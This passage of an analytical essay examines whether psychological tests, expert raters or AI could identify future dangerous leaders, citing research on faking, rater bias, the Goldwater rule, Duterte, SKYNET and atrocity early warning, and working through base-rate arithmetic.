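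Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded that several, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush, had developed hubris syndrome. They based these diagnoses on biographies and public behavior, and they already knew how each career had gone. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher. Outside observers also struggle to tell whether a leader has become arrogant or was already arrogant and has stopped hiding it.

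Records made at the time are better evidence of how a leader changed than people's memories are. Garrard, Owen and colleagues (2014) studied what Thatcher, Blair and John Major said in parliament over their years in office, using Major as a comparison. They found, for example, that Blair used "I" and "me" more as time went on. But three prime ministers are a very small sample, and a leader may say "I" more often for reasons unrelated to hubris, such as defending an unpopular war that he chose.

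Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though with much smaller amounts of power. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made volunteers the leaders of small groups and let them divide real money. Leaders could choose an option that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. Those with more followers and more freedom of choice took more for themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers measured leaders' honesty beforehand and found that honest people made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power later. A screening test based on those early choices would have passed people who later abused their position.

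Another set of studies suggests that power mainly brings out traits people already have. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. If so, an early test could work, provided that it measured how important morality is to a person. Both sets of studies involve small stakes, such as a sum of money or behavior at work, so they provide little evidence about what happens to someone who commands an army for 20 years.

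If power does create dangerous traits in some leaders, screening candidates will miss most of those leaders. In the earlier example of 10,000 plausible leaders, a test with 80% sensitivity and 93% specificity flagged 16 of the 20 dangerous people. Suppose only ten of the 20 have the relevant traits when they take the test. The test flags eight of those ten and about one of the other ten, because it flags people without the traits only as often as it flags harmless people. It now flags about nine dangerous people instead of 16, still flags 699 harmless ones, and its PPV falls from 2.2% to about 1.2%. A more accurate measure of personality would not help identify the other ten, because they do not have the traits yet.

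An agency could test leaders again after they took office, but they would then have the power to dismiss the examiners. Term limits are simpler because they remove every leader after a fixed period, whether or not power has changed them. They might also help with the long-ruling revolutionary leaders in Kim's study, though those leaders are the most able to ignore a term limit.

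## Hidden traits, biased raters and results that voters ignore

Even if psychologists found a trait that reliably separated future tyrants from other politicians, an agency would have to measure it in people with strong reasons to hide it. The agency would also need raters who could put their politics aside, and parties or voters willing to act on the results. Researchers have evidence on each of these problems, although most experiments on faking involve students, job applicants and prisoners.

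### How well people can fake

In faking experiments, volunteers answer a personality questionnaire honestly or try to make the best possible impression. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) combined many such experiments and found that faking improved scores on each of the main personality traits by about half to nearly one standard deviation. Real job applicants seem to exaggerate less. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability than people with nothing at stake, and less than 0.2 higher on other traits. Presidential candidates may exaggerate more than most job applicants because they have more to gain.

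Psychopathy questionnaires are also easy to fake. When Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015) asked 80 detained offenders to present themselves well, the men lowered their scores considerably, often below the usual level for students and the general public.

If every candidate faked by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the agency could simply move its cut-off. But callous people have more to hide, so they may fake more. Suppose dangerous candidates would score 1.2 standard deviations above the others if everyone answered honestly, the gap that Nai and Toros's figures imply for autocrats. If dangerous candidates lower their scores by 0.9 and harmless ones lower theirs by 0.4 (both numbers are invented), the gap shrinks to 0.7 and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.69.

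Many questionnaires include validity scales to detect faking. They contain statements such as "I have never told a lie", and someone who claims too many unlikely virtues is probably faking. Baer and Miller (2002) reviewed studies of these scales on the MMPI-2, a widely used psychiatric questionnaire, and found that people who were hiding problems scored 1.25 standard deviations higher on average than people who answered honestly. If scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest people catches only about 35% of fakers, and one that wrongly flags 10% catches about half. People who know how the scales work are harder to catch, and a serious candidate could afford a coach to explain them.

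Forced-choice questionnaires may work better. They make people choose between statements that sound equally good or equally bad, so no answer is obviously the flattering one. Cao and Drasgow (2019) found that people with a reason to fake raised their scores on these questionnaires only slightly on average. But most of this research concerns ordinary traits and jobs, and the questionnaires are far from the manipulation-proof measure that Althaus and Baumann want.

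### What other people notice

An agency could ask people who know the candidates instead of asking the candidates about themselves. This helps with some traits because first impressions can mislead. Paulhus (1998) studied students in small discussion groups that met seven times. Students who overrated themselves, a habit closely related to narcissism, made a good impression at the first meeting, but the other members viewed them negatively by the last one. Someone who has worked with a candidate for years may therefore know things that an interviewer would miss.

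Strangers can also detect psychopathy to some extent. Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick (2009) showed volunteers clips of five to 20 seconds from interviews with 96 prisoners, and their guesses about psychopathy correlated moderately with formal assessments. The result may not apply to political candidates, because psychopathy is common in a maximum-security prison and these men were not trying to win an election.

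Who chooses the acquaintances matters a lot. Leising, Erbs and Fritz (2010) found that people tend to nominate informants who like them, and that these informants describe them too favorably. An agency could choose the informants itself, but former colleagues are often allies or rivals with reasons to praise or condemn the politician.

### How politics changes a personality profile

Politics strongly affects how people see a candidate's personality. Campbell, Hyatt and colleagues (2018), in *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?*, had 120 Clinton voters and 118 Trump voters rate Donald Trump on 30 narrow personality traits. The two groups agreed only modestly. Clinton voters rated him as much more antagonistic and less conscientious than Trump voters did, while Trump voters mainly saw him as extraverted and emotionally stable.

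The researchers then used expert profiles of various disorders to estimate from these ratings how disordered Trump's personality was. Both groups' ratings produced high estimates for narcissism and psychopathy. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of screening, because it suggests that a politician's own voters can see certain traits. But Trump's voters were rating ordinary traits, not psychopathy itself, and supporters may admire some of the traits that many accounts count toward psychopathy, such as fearlessness.

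Using experts does not necessarily solve the problem. *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (Wright and Tomlinson, 2018) found strong correlations between raters' politics and their ratings of both candidates. It also compared these ratings with those of experts from an earlier study, who rated Trump much as Clinton voters did, and even lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness. The experts may have been right, since moderate voters' ratings are not necessarily accurate, but Trump's supporters would have had little reason to accept the experts' ratings.

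In *Teflon Trump?*, Nai and Maier (2021) surveyed four separate samples of Americans, about 5,700 people in all, between November 2018 and May 2020. Trump's average personality profile hardly changed. This stability could mean that the measure is reliable, or only that two hostile camps each kept their opinion. Nai and Maier warn that voters' ratings in a polarized country are unlikely to reflect a politician's true personality.

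Even a small bias matters when the cut-off is high. Suppose a test flags anyone who scores more than two standard deviations above the average, which is about 2.3% of candidates. If the raters dislike one party and add half a standard deviation to each of its candidates' scores, the test will flag about 6.7% of them, almost three times the share it would flag without the bias.

### The Goldwater rule

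In 1964, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* reports that 2,417 replied and that 1,189 called him unfit, which was nearly half of those who replied but fewer than one in ten of those asked. Goldwater lost the election and later won a defamation suit against *Fact*. Because he never became president, nobody can say whether the 1,189 were right.

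In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. Psychiatrists may discuss mental health in general, but they should not give a professional opinion about a public figure without examining them and getting their consent. Declaring a politician healthy breaks the rule as well. In a later statement, *APA Calls for End to 'Armchair' Psychiatry*, the association argues that such opinions undermine the profession's credibility and patients' relationships with their doctors. It can enforce the rule only against its own members. Psychologists have no equivalent. In Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017), an official of the American Psychoanalytic Association says that a member's public diagnosis would be unprofessional but not an ethical violation.

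Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, in *The Goldwater Rule* (2017), argue that the rule rests on doubtful science because unstructured interviews have questionable validity, while reports from acquaintances and records of a person's life can be informative. Lilienfeld (2017), in *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump*, says there is "negligible" evidence that a valid diagnosis requires a direct interview. Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey, in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, add that expert witnesses and insurers already make diagnoses without interviews, and consider the rule an excessive reaction to an embarrassing episode.

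These critics are probably right that an interview is not essential. It may even be a disadvantage in diagnosing psychopathy, since charming liars are most convincing in conversation. But the quality of a diagnosis from a distance depends on the informants, and few informants about a president are neutral.

In 2026 a group of American doctors openly disregarded the Goldwater rule. In a statement in the Congressional Record (2026) for April 30, 36 physicians and other professionals, including Kroll and Pouncey, called Trump "mentally unfit" and urged steps to remove him. They wrote that they had not examined him and that a formal diagnosis was not their role. That disclaimer does not satisfy the rule, which covers every professional opinion, not only diagnoses. According to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026), the signatories thought silence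 would be unethical in the circumstances.

The statement differs from screening because it relies mostly on Trump's behavior as president, including threats of violence and what the signatories describe as cognitive decline. Much of their alarm is also about the president's power to order a nuclear launch, which nobody has the authority to overrule. They recall that in 1974 the defense secretary reportedly told the military to clear any orders from Richard Nixon with him or Henry Kissinger first. A law requiring a second person's consent to a launch would protect against an unstable president without anyone having to diagnose him.

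*Trump, 80, Is Psychotic and It's Getting Worse, Says Cognitive Doctor* (Tomazin, 2026) reports that in October the psychologist Vincent Greenwood went further. He described Trump as a clinical psychopath and said this was grounds for considering the 25th Amendment, under which the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve. The headline confuses psychopathy with psychosis, a mistake that newspapers would probably repeat if an agency published test results. A White House spokesman called the claim "armchair diagnosis for political purposes" but also used a psychiatric label himself, telling Greenwood to seek treatment for "Trump Derangement Syndrome". This is not a recognized disorder, but *Psychiatrist Warns Trump Derangement Syndrome Is 'Deadly Serious' and Requires APA Recognition* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a psychiatrist's campaign to have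 it recognized.

### When the government employs the psychiatrists

Bandy Lee, a psychiatrist who signed the April statement, warns in *‘Trump Needs “Hospital-Level Care” as Midterms Test “Fragile Mental State”’* (2026) that "Soviet-style psychiatry" could become a convenient weapon if the public cannot tell political claims from medical ones.

From the 1960s onward, the Soviet authorities sent many dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness that developed so slowly that the patient might seem almost normal. Psychiatrists could count stubbornness, conflict with the authorities or a wish to reform society as symptoms. Robert van Voren, who campaigned against this abuse of psychiatry and later wrote a history of it, concluded that the abuse affected thousands of people. He thought many psychiatrists sincerely believed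 in the diagnosis, partly because they could not otherwise understand why anyone would risk everything for a cause that seemed hopeless.

In 1969, two psychiatric panels examined Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general who defended the rights of the Crimean Tatars. The first, in Tashkent, found him sane. The second, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, declared him mentally ill, and the authorities held him until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him a few years later found no mental illness. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, had already reached the same conclusion from documents alone. A Soviet court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labor camp and three in exile.

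Gluzman's opinion would have broken the Goldwater rule because he had not examined the patient. The Serbsky psychiatrists had, and they reached the wrong conclusion. In this case, at least, the examiner's independence mattered far more than a personal interview.

An authoritarian government could use a leadership test to bar an opponent without having to prove a crime, though the test would not put anyone in a hospital. "Grandiose" and "manipulative" could describe almost any successful campaigner. Even honest examiners could be biased, since forensic experts tend to favor whoever hires them in ordinary court cases. Sparrow's point about moral enhancement applies here too, since a country whose institutions could keep a testing agency honest might not need one.

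### Rodrigo Duterte's psychological report

Filipino voters learned of a psychologist's unfavorable report on Rodrigo Duterte, a leading presidential candidate, before they voted. Duterte had been mayor of Davao City for much of the time since 1988. In 1998, his wife, Elizabeth Zimmerman, asked a court to annul their marriage. In *Understanding Duterte*, Lozada (2016) describes a report that Natividad Dayan, a former president of the International Council of Psychologists, wrote for the case. Dayan concluded that Duterte had "Antisocial Narcissistic Personality Disorder". She described him as highly impulsive, grossly indifferent to other people's feelings and seldom feeling guilt or remorse. The court granted the annulment.

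The broadcaster ABS-CBN published Lozada's article on April 20, 2016, less than three weeks before the election. Duterte's daughter Sara did not dispute the findings, but said they concerned her parents' marriage and not her father's work as a public servant. According to Rappler, Duterte's running mate, Alan Peter Cayetano, replied that 60% to 70% of the wording in such annulment cases was standard. Duterte called the matter private. Zimmerman, who had brought the case, was by then touring the country on a bus to campaign for Duterte.

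Cayetano had an interest in dismissing the report, and his percentage is hard to check, but Philippine law makes his point plausible. Most couples could not divorce, so many relied on a rule that let courts annul a marriage if one spouse was "psychologically incapacitated" when it began. In 1997 the Supreme Court said that experts should identify the medical or clinical cause. A petitioner in 1998 therefore needed a psychologist to find something seriously and lastingly wrong with one of the spouses. Dayan found that Duterte's disorder had existed before the wedding, as the rule required.

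Duterte won with about 39% of the vote, well ahead of his nearest rival's 23%. The Philippines has no runoff, so he became president although most voters had chosen someone else. Some of them may have taken the report seriously, but nobody can tell how many, because voters already had much more direct evidence. As Lozada notes, Duterte had said on television, perhaps in jest, that he was the Davao Death Squad, a group accused of killing suspected criminals. He had also warned that up to 100,000 criminals might die if he became president.

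Thousands of people did die in his campaign against drugs. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports a police count of more than 6,000 deaths during his presidency and claims by human rights groups of as many as 30,000. The campaign was popular, at least at first. In a December 2016 poll by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine research institute, about 85% of adults said they were satisfied with it. Many voters seem to have understood what Duterte was offering and wanted it, so a warning that he lacked remorse was unlikely to change their minds.

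The Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. *ICC judges commit Duterte to full trial* (Valderama, 2026) reports that the International Criminal Court's judges unanimously confirmed all the charges of crimes against humanity on April 23, 2026. The trial opened on November 30. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors call a sample of a much larger number. The first charge covers Duterte's time as mayor, when he allegedly founded and led the Davao Death Squad. *ICC deputy prosecutor* (Gavilan, 2026) quotes the deputy prosecutor's opening claim that Duterte was "clear and unapologetic" about his aim to neutralize alleged criminals, including by murder.

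Duterte, now 81, pleaded not guilty and denies authorizing illegal killings. His lawyers say the deaths do not amount to crimes against humanity. Gulf News' *From Maria Ressa's emotional testimony to Duterte's own words* (2026) reports that the prosecution has relied heavily on videos of his speeches. The defense accuses prosecutors of leaving out passages in which he told the police to obey the law. A verdict is probably months or years away.

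If the prosecutors are right, Dayan's report looks like an excellent warning. She wrote it about 18 years before the election, for a purpose unconnected with politics, and described Duterte as having little remorse. Because she wrote it so early, it was also free of the hindsight about his presidency that affects most studies of leaders' personalities. But he had already governed a city for about ten years, so her report does not show what he was like before he had power.

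This is weak evidence for screening because it is a single case that people remember for its outcome. Nobody has collected the reports on other politicians with annulled marriages and counted how many received a similar diagnosis and harmed no one. Suppose psychologists in annulment cases find a serious personality disorder in 90% of dangerous spouses and 60% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. If 2% of politicians are dangerous, a diagnosis raises a politician's chance of being dangerous to about 3%.

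Dayan also made no prediction about killings. She thought Duterte could not reflect on the consequences of his actions, yet he went on to govern a large city for many years and win a national election. His record as mayor and his own promises were far more specific warnings than her diagnosis, and were available without a psychologist. Only a binding test, or a law against candidates who threatened to kill people, could have kept him off the ballot.

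### Indonesia's compulsory examinations

Indonesia does have a binding test. Since 2001, its constitution has required presidential candidates to be mentally and physically capable of doing the job. Before an election, a team of doctors examines each candidate's physical and mental health and reports to the electoral commission. The psychiatric part has included interviews and a version of the MMPI, the type of questionnaire covered in Baer and Miller's review. The examination was designed to find illnesses and disabilities that would prevent someone from governing, not to predict atrocities.

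The best-known exclusion was for physical health rather than dark traits. In 2004 the commission rejected Abdurrahman Wahid, a former president who was almost blind and had suffered strokes. His supporters complained that the health rules targeted him. He had already been president with much the same disabilities, so voters knew what to expect. No presidential candidate seems to have failed because of a personality disorder.

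Prabowo Subianto passed the examination before the elections of 2014, 2019 and 2024, and won the last of them. The army had discharged him in 1998 after soldiers under his command abducted pro-democracy activists. No court has tried him over the abductions, and it would be odd for a medical panel to decide whether he was to blame. So a candidate can pass the examination while questions about his past conduct remain unsettled, even though many voters would consider them more important than his answers to a questionnaire.

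Public records are too limited to show how well the psychological tests work. The commission announces whether candidates are fit but does not publish their scores, and no published study appears to compare the results with what presidents later did. Such a study would reveal little anyway, because only three people have won a direct presidential election since these began in 2004.

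## Whether AI can predict dangerous people better

A psychologist who relies on an interview and a questionnaire gets only a small sample of what a candidate has said and done. An AI system could go through every speech, vote, court filing and published recollection, in any language, and apply the same criteria throughout. Assessing 10,000 people with the HCR-20 would take about 150,000 person-hours, while software could assess them all every month at little cost. Payments from lawyers would not bias the results toward one side, but whoever trained or instructed the software still could.

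AI is also improving quickly at related tasks, including forecasting world events and judging personality from what people write.

### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions come from data series, including one on armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events that require more judgment. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters for the first time.

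The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with today's AI. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects to using this old baseline. But a live contest gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which could easily be luck.

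AI can therefore forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions like these. Questions about dangerous candidates are harder. ForecastBench can give a system its first full score after 50 days, while a screening agency would need to know what someone might do over decades. Forecasters on the market questions also see the current market price, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price by August 2026. A screening agency would have no market price for whether a 35-year-old legislator would commit an atrocity as president.

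Screening a candidate also means predicting what the person would do if they gained power, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

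Even with an accurate conditional forecast, we may not know whether excluding someone would help. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a massacre is more likely if a certain general becomes president. This might be because the general can win only if the country is already close to civil war, and another president facing the same crisis might order the same massacre. Alexander suggests that AI could deal with this by forecasting far more combinations of conditions than a person could. To test such forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real country.

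### Judging personality from words

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, tested whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude could judge personality. More than 160 people kept short video diaries or recorded whatever was on their minds. The researchers gave their words to the chatbots and asked them to answer a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a press release about the study, reports that the answers were very similar to people's ratings of themselves and that older methods of text analysis did much worse. The AI's ratings also predicted people's stress levels and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. (The release contradicts itself on whether the study compared AI with friends and family.)

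This result is impressive for ordinary volunteers, but it is less reassuring about manipulative politicians, because a screening agency could not trust their ratings of themselves.

AI can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. PsyPost's *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem* describes research in which some models did well partly because writers had mentioned their own personality type. Accuracy dropped when the researchers removed those mentions. This problem would be worse in tests on historical leaders. A language model that rates Stalin's early letters as callous may have identified him as the author and drawn on accounts of the purges in its training data. Removing his name might not be enough. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before he took power.

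Researchers have also tried to estimate dark traits directly. StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) reports on a study by Maxim Leberecht and colleagues in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. They used the 15 most recent Facebook posts of each of 266 people, who had also filled in questionnaires on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They then tested how closely seven programs could predict the questionnaire scores from 144 features, mostly about word use. Random forest, a method that averages many small decision trees, was the most accurate for all three traits and did clearly better than the other programs in 15 of 18 comparisons.

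The headline claims much more than the study found. The study's error measure can rank the programs against one another, but it doesn't show how accurate any of them was and gives no sensitivity or specificity. Age and gender, which reveal very little about an individual candidate, mattered about as much as word choice in predicting narcissism and slightly more in predicting Machiavellianism.

Even a program that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would only measure a trait. If posts are related to violence only through the trait, then

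correlation of posts with violence = (correlation of posts with trait) × (correlation of trait with violence)

Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, note that existing risk estimates rarely correlate with violence above 0.40. Suppose the trait correlates with violence at 0.40, and the AI's estimate of the trait correlates with the questionnaire at 0.60. The AI's estimate would then correlate with violence at only 0.24, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 when half the group is violent. That is no better than the weakest of the violence tools that Ogonah and colleagues pooled.

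An AI could avoid this loss by learning to predict behavior directly. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires from 114 Reddit users with nearly 57,000 of their comments. Sadistic and psychopathic tendencies had the strongest links with openly toxic language, but existing formulas for estimating dark traits from text did not match the questionnaires well. The behavior studied was only online rudeness. To learn to predict atrocities directly, an AI would need examples of people who had committed them.

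### Violence in hospital

Psychiatric hospitals can supply many more examples of violence. In *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 346 patients with schizophrenia in Liaoning, China, of whom 123 became violent in hospital. Their model combined 18 facts from each patient's records with 39 behaviors that nurses rated every week. On patients held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 84%.

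These percentages mean that the model flagged 29 of the 37 violent patients and correctly left 56 of the 67 others unflagged. It flagged 40 patients in total, so its PPV was about 73%. This is much better than the older violence tools achieved in independent studies. But all the patients came from one hospital, more than a third were violent, and violence included raising a fist or smashing a window. With only 37 violent patients in the test group, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to 89%. If the model were equally accurate among plausible leaders with a base rate of 0.2%, its PPV would be just under 1%.

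The facts from patients' records and the nurses' ratings each had an AUC of 0.80 on their own, and combining them raised it to 0.87. Regularized logistic regression, a fairly simple method, did better than five alternatives, including a neural network. The improvement seems to have come from fresh information about how patients were behaving, such as anger and insomnia, and not from a more powerful algorithm. This supports the hope that AI could predict violence better by monitoring people continuously, but it is much weaker support for predicting violence from character years in advance.

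### What a stronger model could fix

More capable AI would reduce some of the obstacles to predicting which leaders are dangerous, but not all of them.

AI has few past cases to learn from. A common rule of thumb for simple statistical models is that they need at least ten cases of the outcome for each predictor. By that rule, a model based on the 30 to 60 mass killings that probably began between 1989 and 2018 could use only three to six predictors. Language models are less limited by this because they have already learned a lot about people from other text. They might also learn from more common kinds of abuse, such as corruption or the bullying of subordinates. A stronger model may therefore need fewer cases to learn from, but testing its predictions would take just as many. If the people it flagged were barred from power, no one could observe whether the predictions about them were correct.

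Circumstances also change. Twentieth-century dictators relied on mass parties, secret police and large armies, whereas a future one might rely on drones and AI officials. Lee and colleagues note that existing risk instruments become less valid as the people assessed become more ethnically diverse, so a single test may not work worldwide. A stronger model might adapt to a new setting faster than a fixed checklist, but it could still go wrong when there is no close precedent. Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it had solved one by November.

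The best evidence on chance comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. Researchers in 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables about the families, collected up to the age of nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organizers then checked the predictions against answers that the teams had not seen. They measured accuracy by

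R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors. The teams used very different methods, but they tended to make large errors about the same children.

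AI has improved enormously since then, and these results do not set a limit on what it can do. To study where the limit lies, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They distinguish two sources of error. Learning errors occur when a model has too few examples to find the true pattern, and a stronger model or a larger dataset can reduce them. Other errors occur because the data leave out things that affect the outcome. Better records can reduce some of these, but records made when a child is nine cannot include later events, such as an accident or help from a neighbor.

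Even an AI with complete information about every candidate could have a low PPV, because whether a leader commits an atrocity can depend partly on chance, such as which crises arise. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plausible leaders would each have a 20% chance of committing an atrocity in power, and that the other 9,900 would each have a 0.1% chance. An AI that estimated these probabilities exactly could flag the 100 high-risk people, but only about 20 of them would commit an atrocity, so the PPV would be 20%. About ten of the people it cleared would also commit one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much chance matters for leaders.

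People would also adapt once they knew an AI was scoring them. A candidate could run a draft speech through a similar model and revise it until the score improved. Even people with nothing to hide are becoming harder to tell apart by their writing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts that found AI tools make writing styles more similar and could hide clues to personality.

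Indirect tests may at first be harder to cheat. *Machine-learning models can detect elevated psychopathy and sadism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models could identify high levels of these two traits from how funny and how cruel people found various memes and cartoons. The models could not identify Machiavellianism, the trait most closely connected with deceiving others for gain. Once candidates knew about such a test, they could stop calling cruel pictures funny. A stronger model might catch more of this pretense, but candidates would also have stronger models to help them pretend.

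### SKYNET

Governments have already used machine learning to search for dangerous people. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides from 2012 about SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) program. SKYNET analyzed the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers. The records showed where phones traveled and how people used them, for example whether they often swapped SIM cards or only received calls.

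The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. Its analysts trained the program on six of them and a random sample of other phone users, then checked whether it could find the seventh. The slides give a false-positive rate of 0.18% at a cut-off that missed half of the couriers. Among 55 million people, that rate would wrongly flag 99,000. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, which is probably an overestimate, the program would find 500 of them and the PPV would be about 0.5%.

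The slides also describe a later version with a false-positive rate of 0.008%, which would wrongly flag about 4,400 people. With the same 1,000 couriers, the PPV would be about 10%, a large improvement. But seven people are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. If the program had found four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 18% to 90%. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, similarly told Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test the model.

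Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had one of the highest scores. A slide labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The program had found a real pattern in his phone records, but his work as a journalist explained it. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his reporting required him to travel to the same places and contact the same people as a courier might.

It is much less clear what happened to the people SKYNET flagged. In 2016, Ars Technica ran an article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, headlined with the claim that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the evidence did not support this. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, had said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", so records of this kind did contribute to some strikes, but the slides do not show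 that a SKYNET score ever led to one. An agency also has good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him, since he may lead it to his superiors.

### The UK's homicide prediction project

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a British government study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice had been working with the Home Office and the police to see whether data about offenders could improve predictions of who would kill. It later renamed the study "Sharing data to improve risk assessment".

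The documents refer to data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch says some of these people have no convictions and that the data cover sensitive matters such as self-harm and being a victim of domestic abuse. The ministry says it used data only on people with at least one conviction. In April 2025 it described the project as research only and promised to publish a report. It had not announced any use of the model in real cases.

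Predicting who will kill would be very difficult even for a good model. England and Wales have recently recorded between 500 and 600 homicides a year. Suppose 250 people in a database of 300,000 each commit one of these homicides, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. It would flag 200 of the killers and almost 21,000 other people, so its PPV would be about 1%. The ministry has one advantage over anyone screening candidates, because it can check its predictions against hundreds of homicides every year.

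### Detecting preparations

The strongest case for AI is that it could look for signs that someone has begun to prepare an atrocity. This avoids many of the problems with predicting behavior from traits. Preparations are specific acts, they usually happen within months of the harm, and investigators can check them against other evidence. Harmless people are also much less likely to stockpile weapons and draw up lists of victims than to be arrogant or callous.

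Better detection would not have been enough to prevent the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, because the United Nations had a warning and did not act on it. On January 11, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled his superiors in New York about an informant who was training a militia. The informant had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire's warning relied on this account and did not depend on a psychological profile of anyone in the government. The informant also offered to reveal a weapons cache, but UN headquarters refused to let Dallaire raid it. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people.

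The advantage is a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60% of governments about to begin a mass killing arm a militia and list its victims beforehand, and that 0.3% of other governments do both in a given year. The likelihood ratio is then 200. If 0.5% of governments begin a mass killing each year, the odds rise from 1 to 199 to roughly 1 to 1, so the PPV is about 50%. These percentages are guesses, but a ratio near 200 would be far higher than any study of personality has found.

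Combining different kinds of evidence can raise the PPV further if they aren't wrong in the same cases. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrew many of them, so a prediction of invasion based on troop movements alone would have been wrong. It built up its forces again that autumn. In January 2022, Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had also moved blood supplies toward the border. Blood spoils, so an army has much less reason to send it to an exercise. Russia invaded on February 24.

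AI is well suited to this work because it can compare satellite images every day, search shipping records, and transcribe local radio in languages that few analysts speak. It can also learn what is normal from thousands of harmless military exercises, which make its specificity far easier to measure than that of a test for future leaders. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used more than four million newspaper articles to forecast outbreaks of conflict, including in countries that had been peaceful. They estimated that early intervention could save a great deal even when many warnings were false. Their model predicts which countries are at risk without assessing anyone's character.

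A leader who already commands an army may need very few preparations, and may be able to hide them or disguise them as training. Better AI cannot find plans that candidates for office have not yet made.

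## What it would mean for AI to act on such predictions

If a candidate has made no plans, an AI has only a probability to act on. In the example of 10,000 plausible future leaders, the test flags 16 of the 20 who would commit a mass atrocity, along with 699 harmless people. An AI that acted against everyone flagged would therefore act unjustly against about 44 harmless people for each dangerous one.

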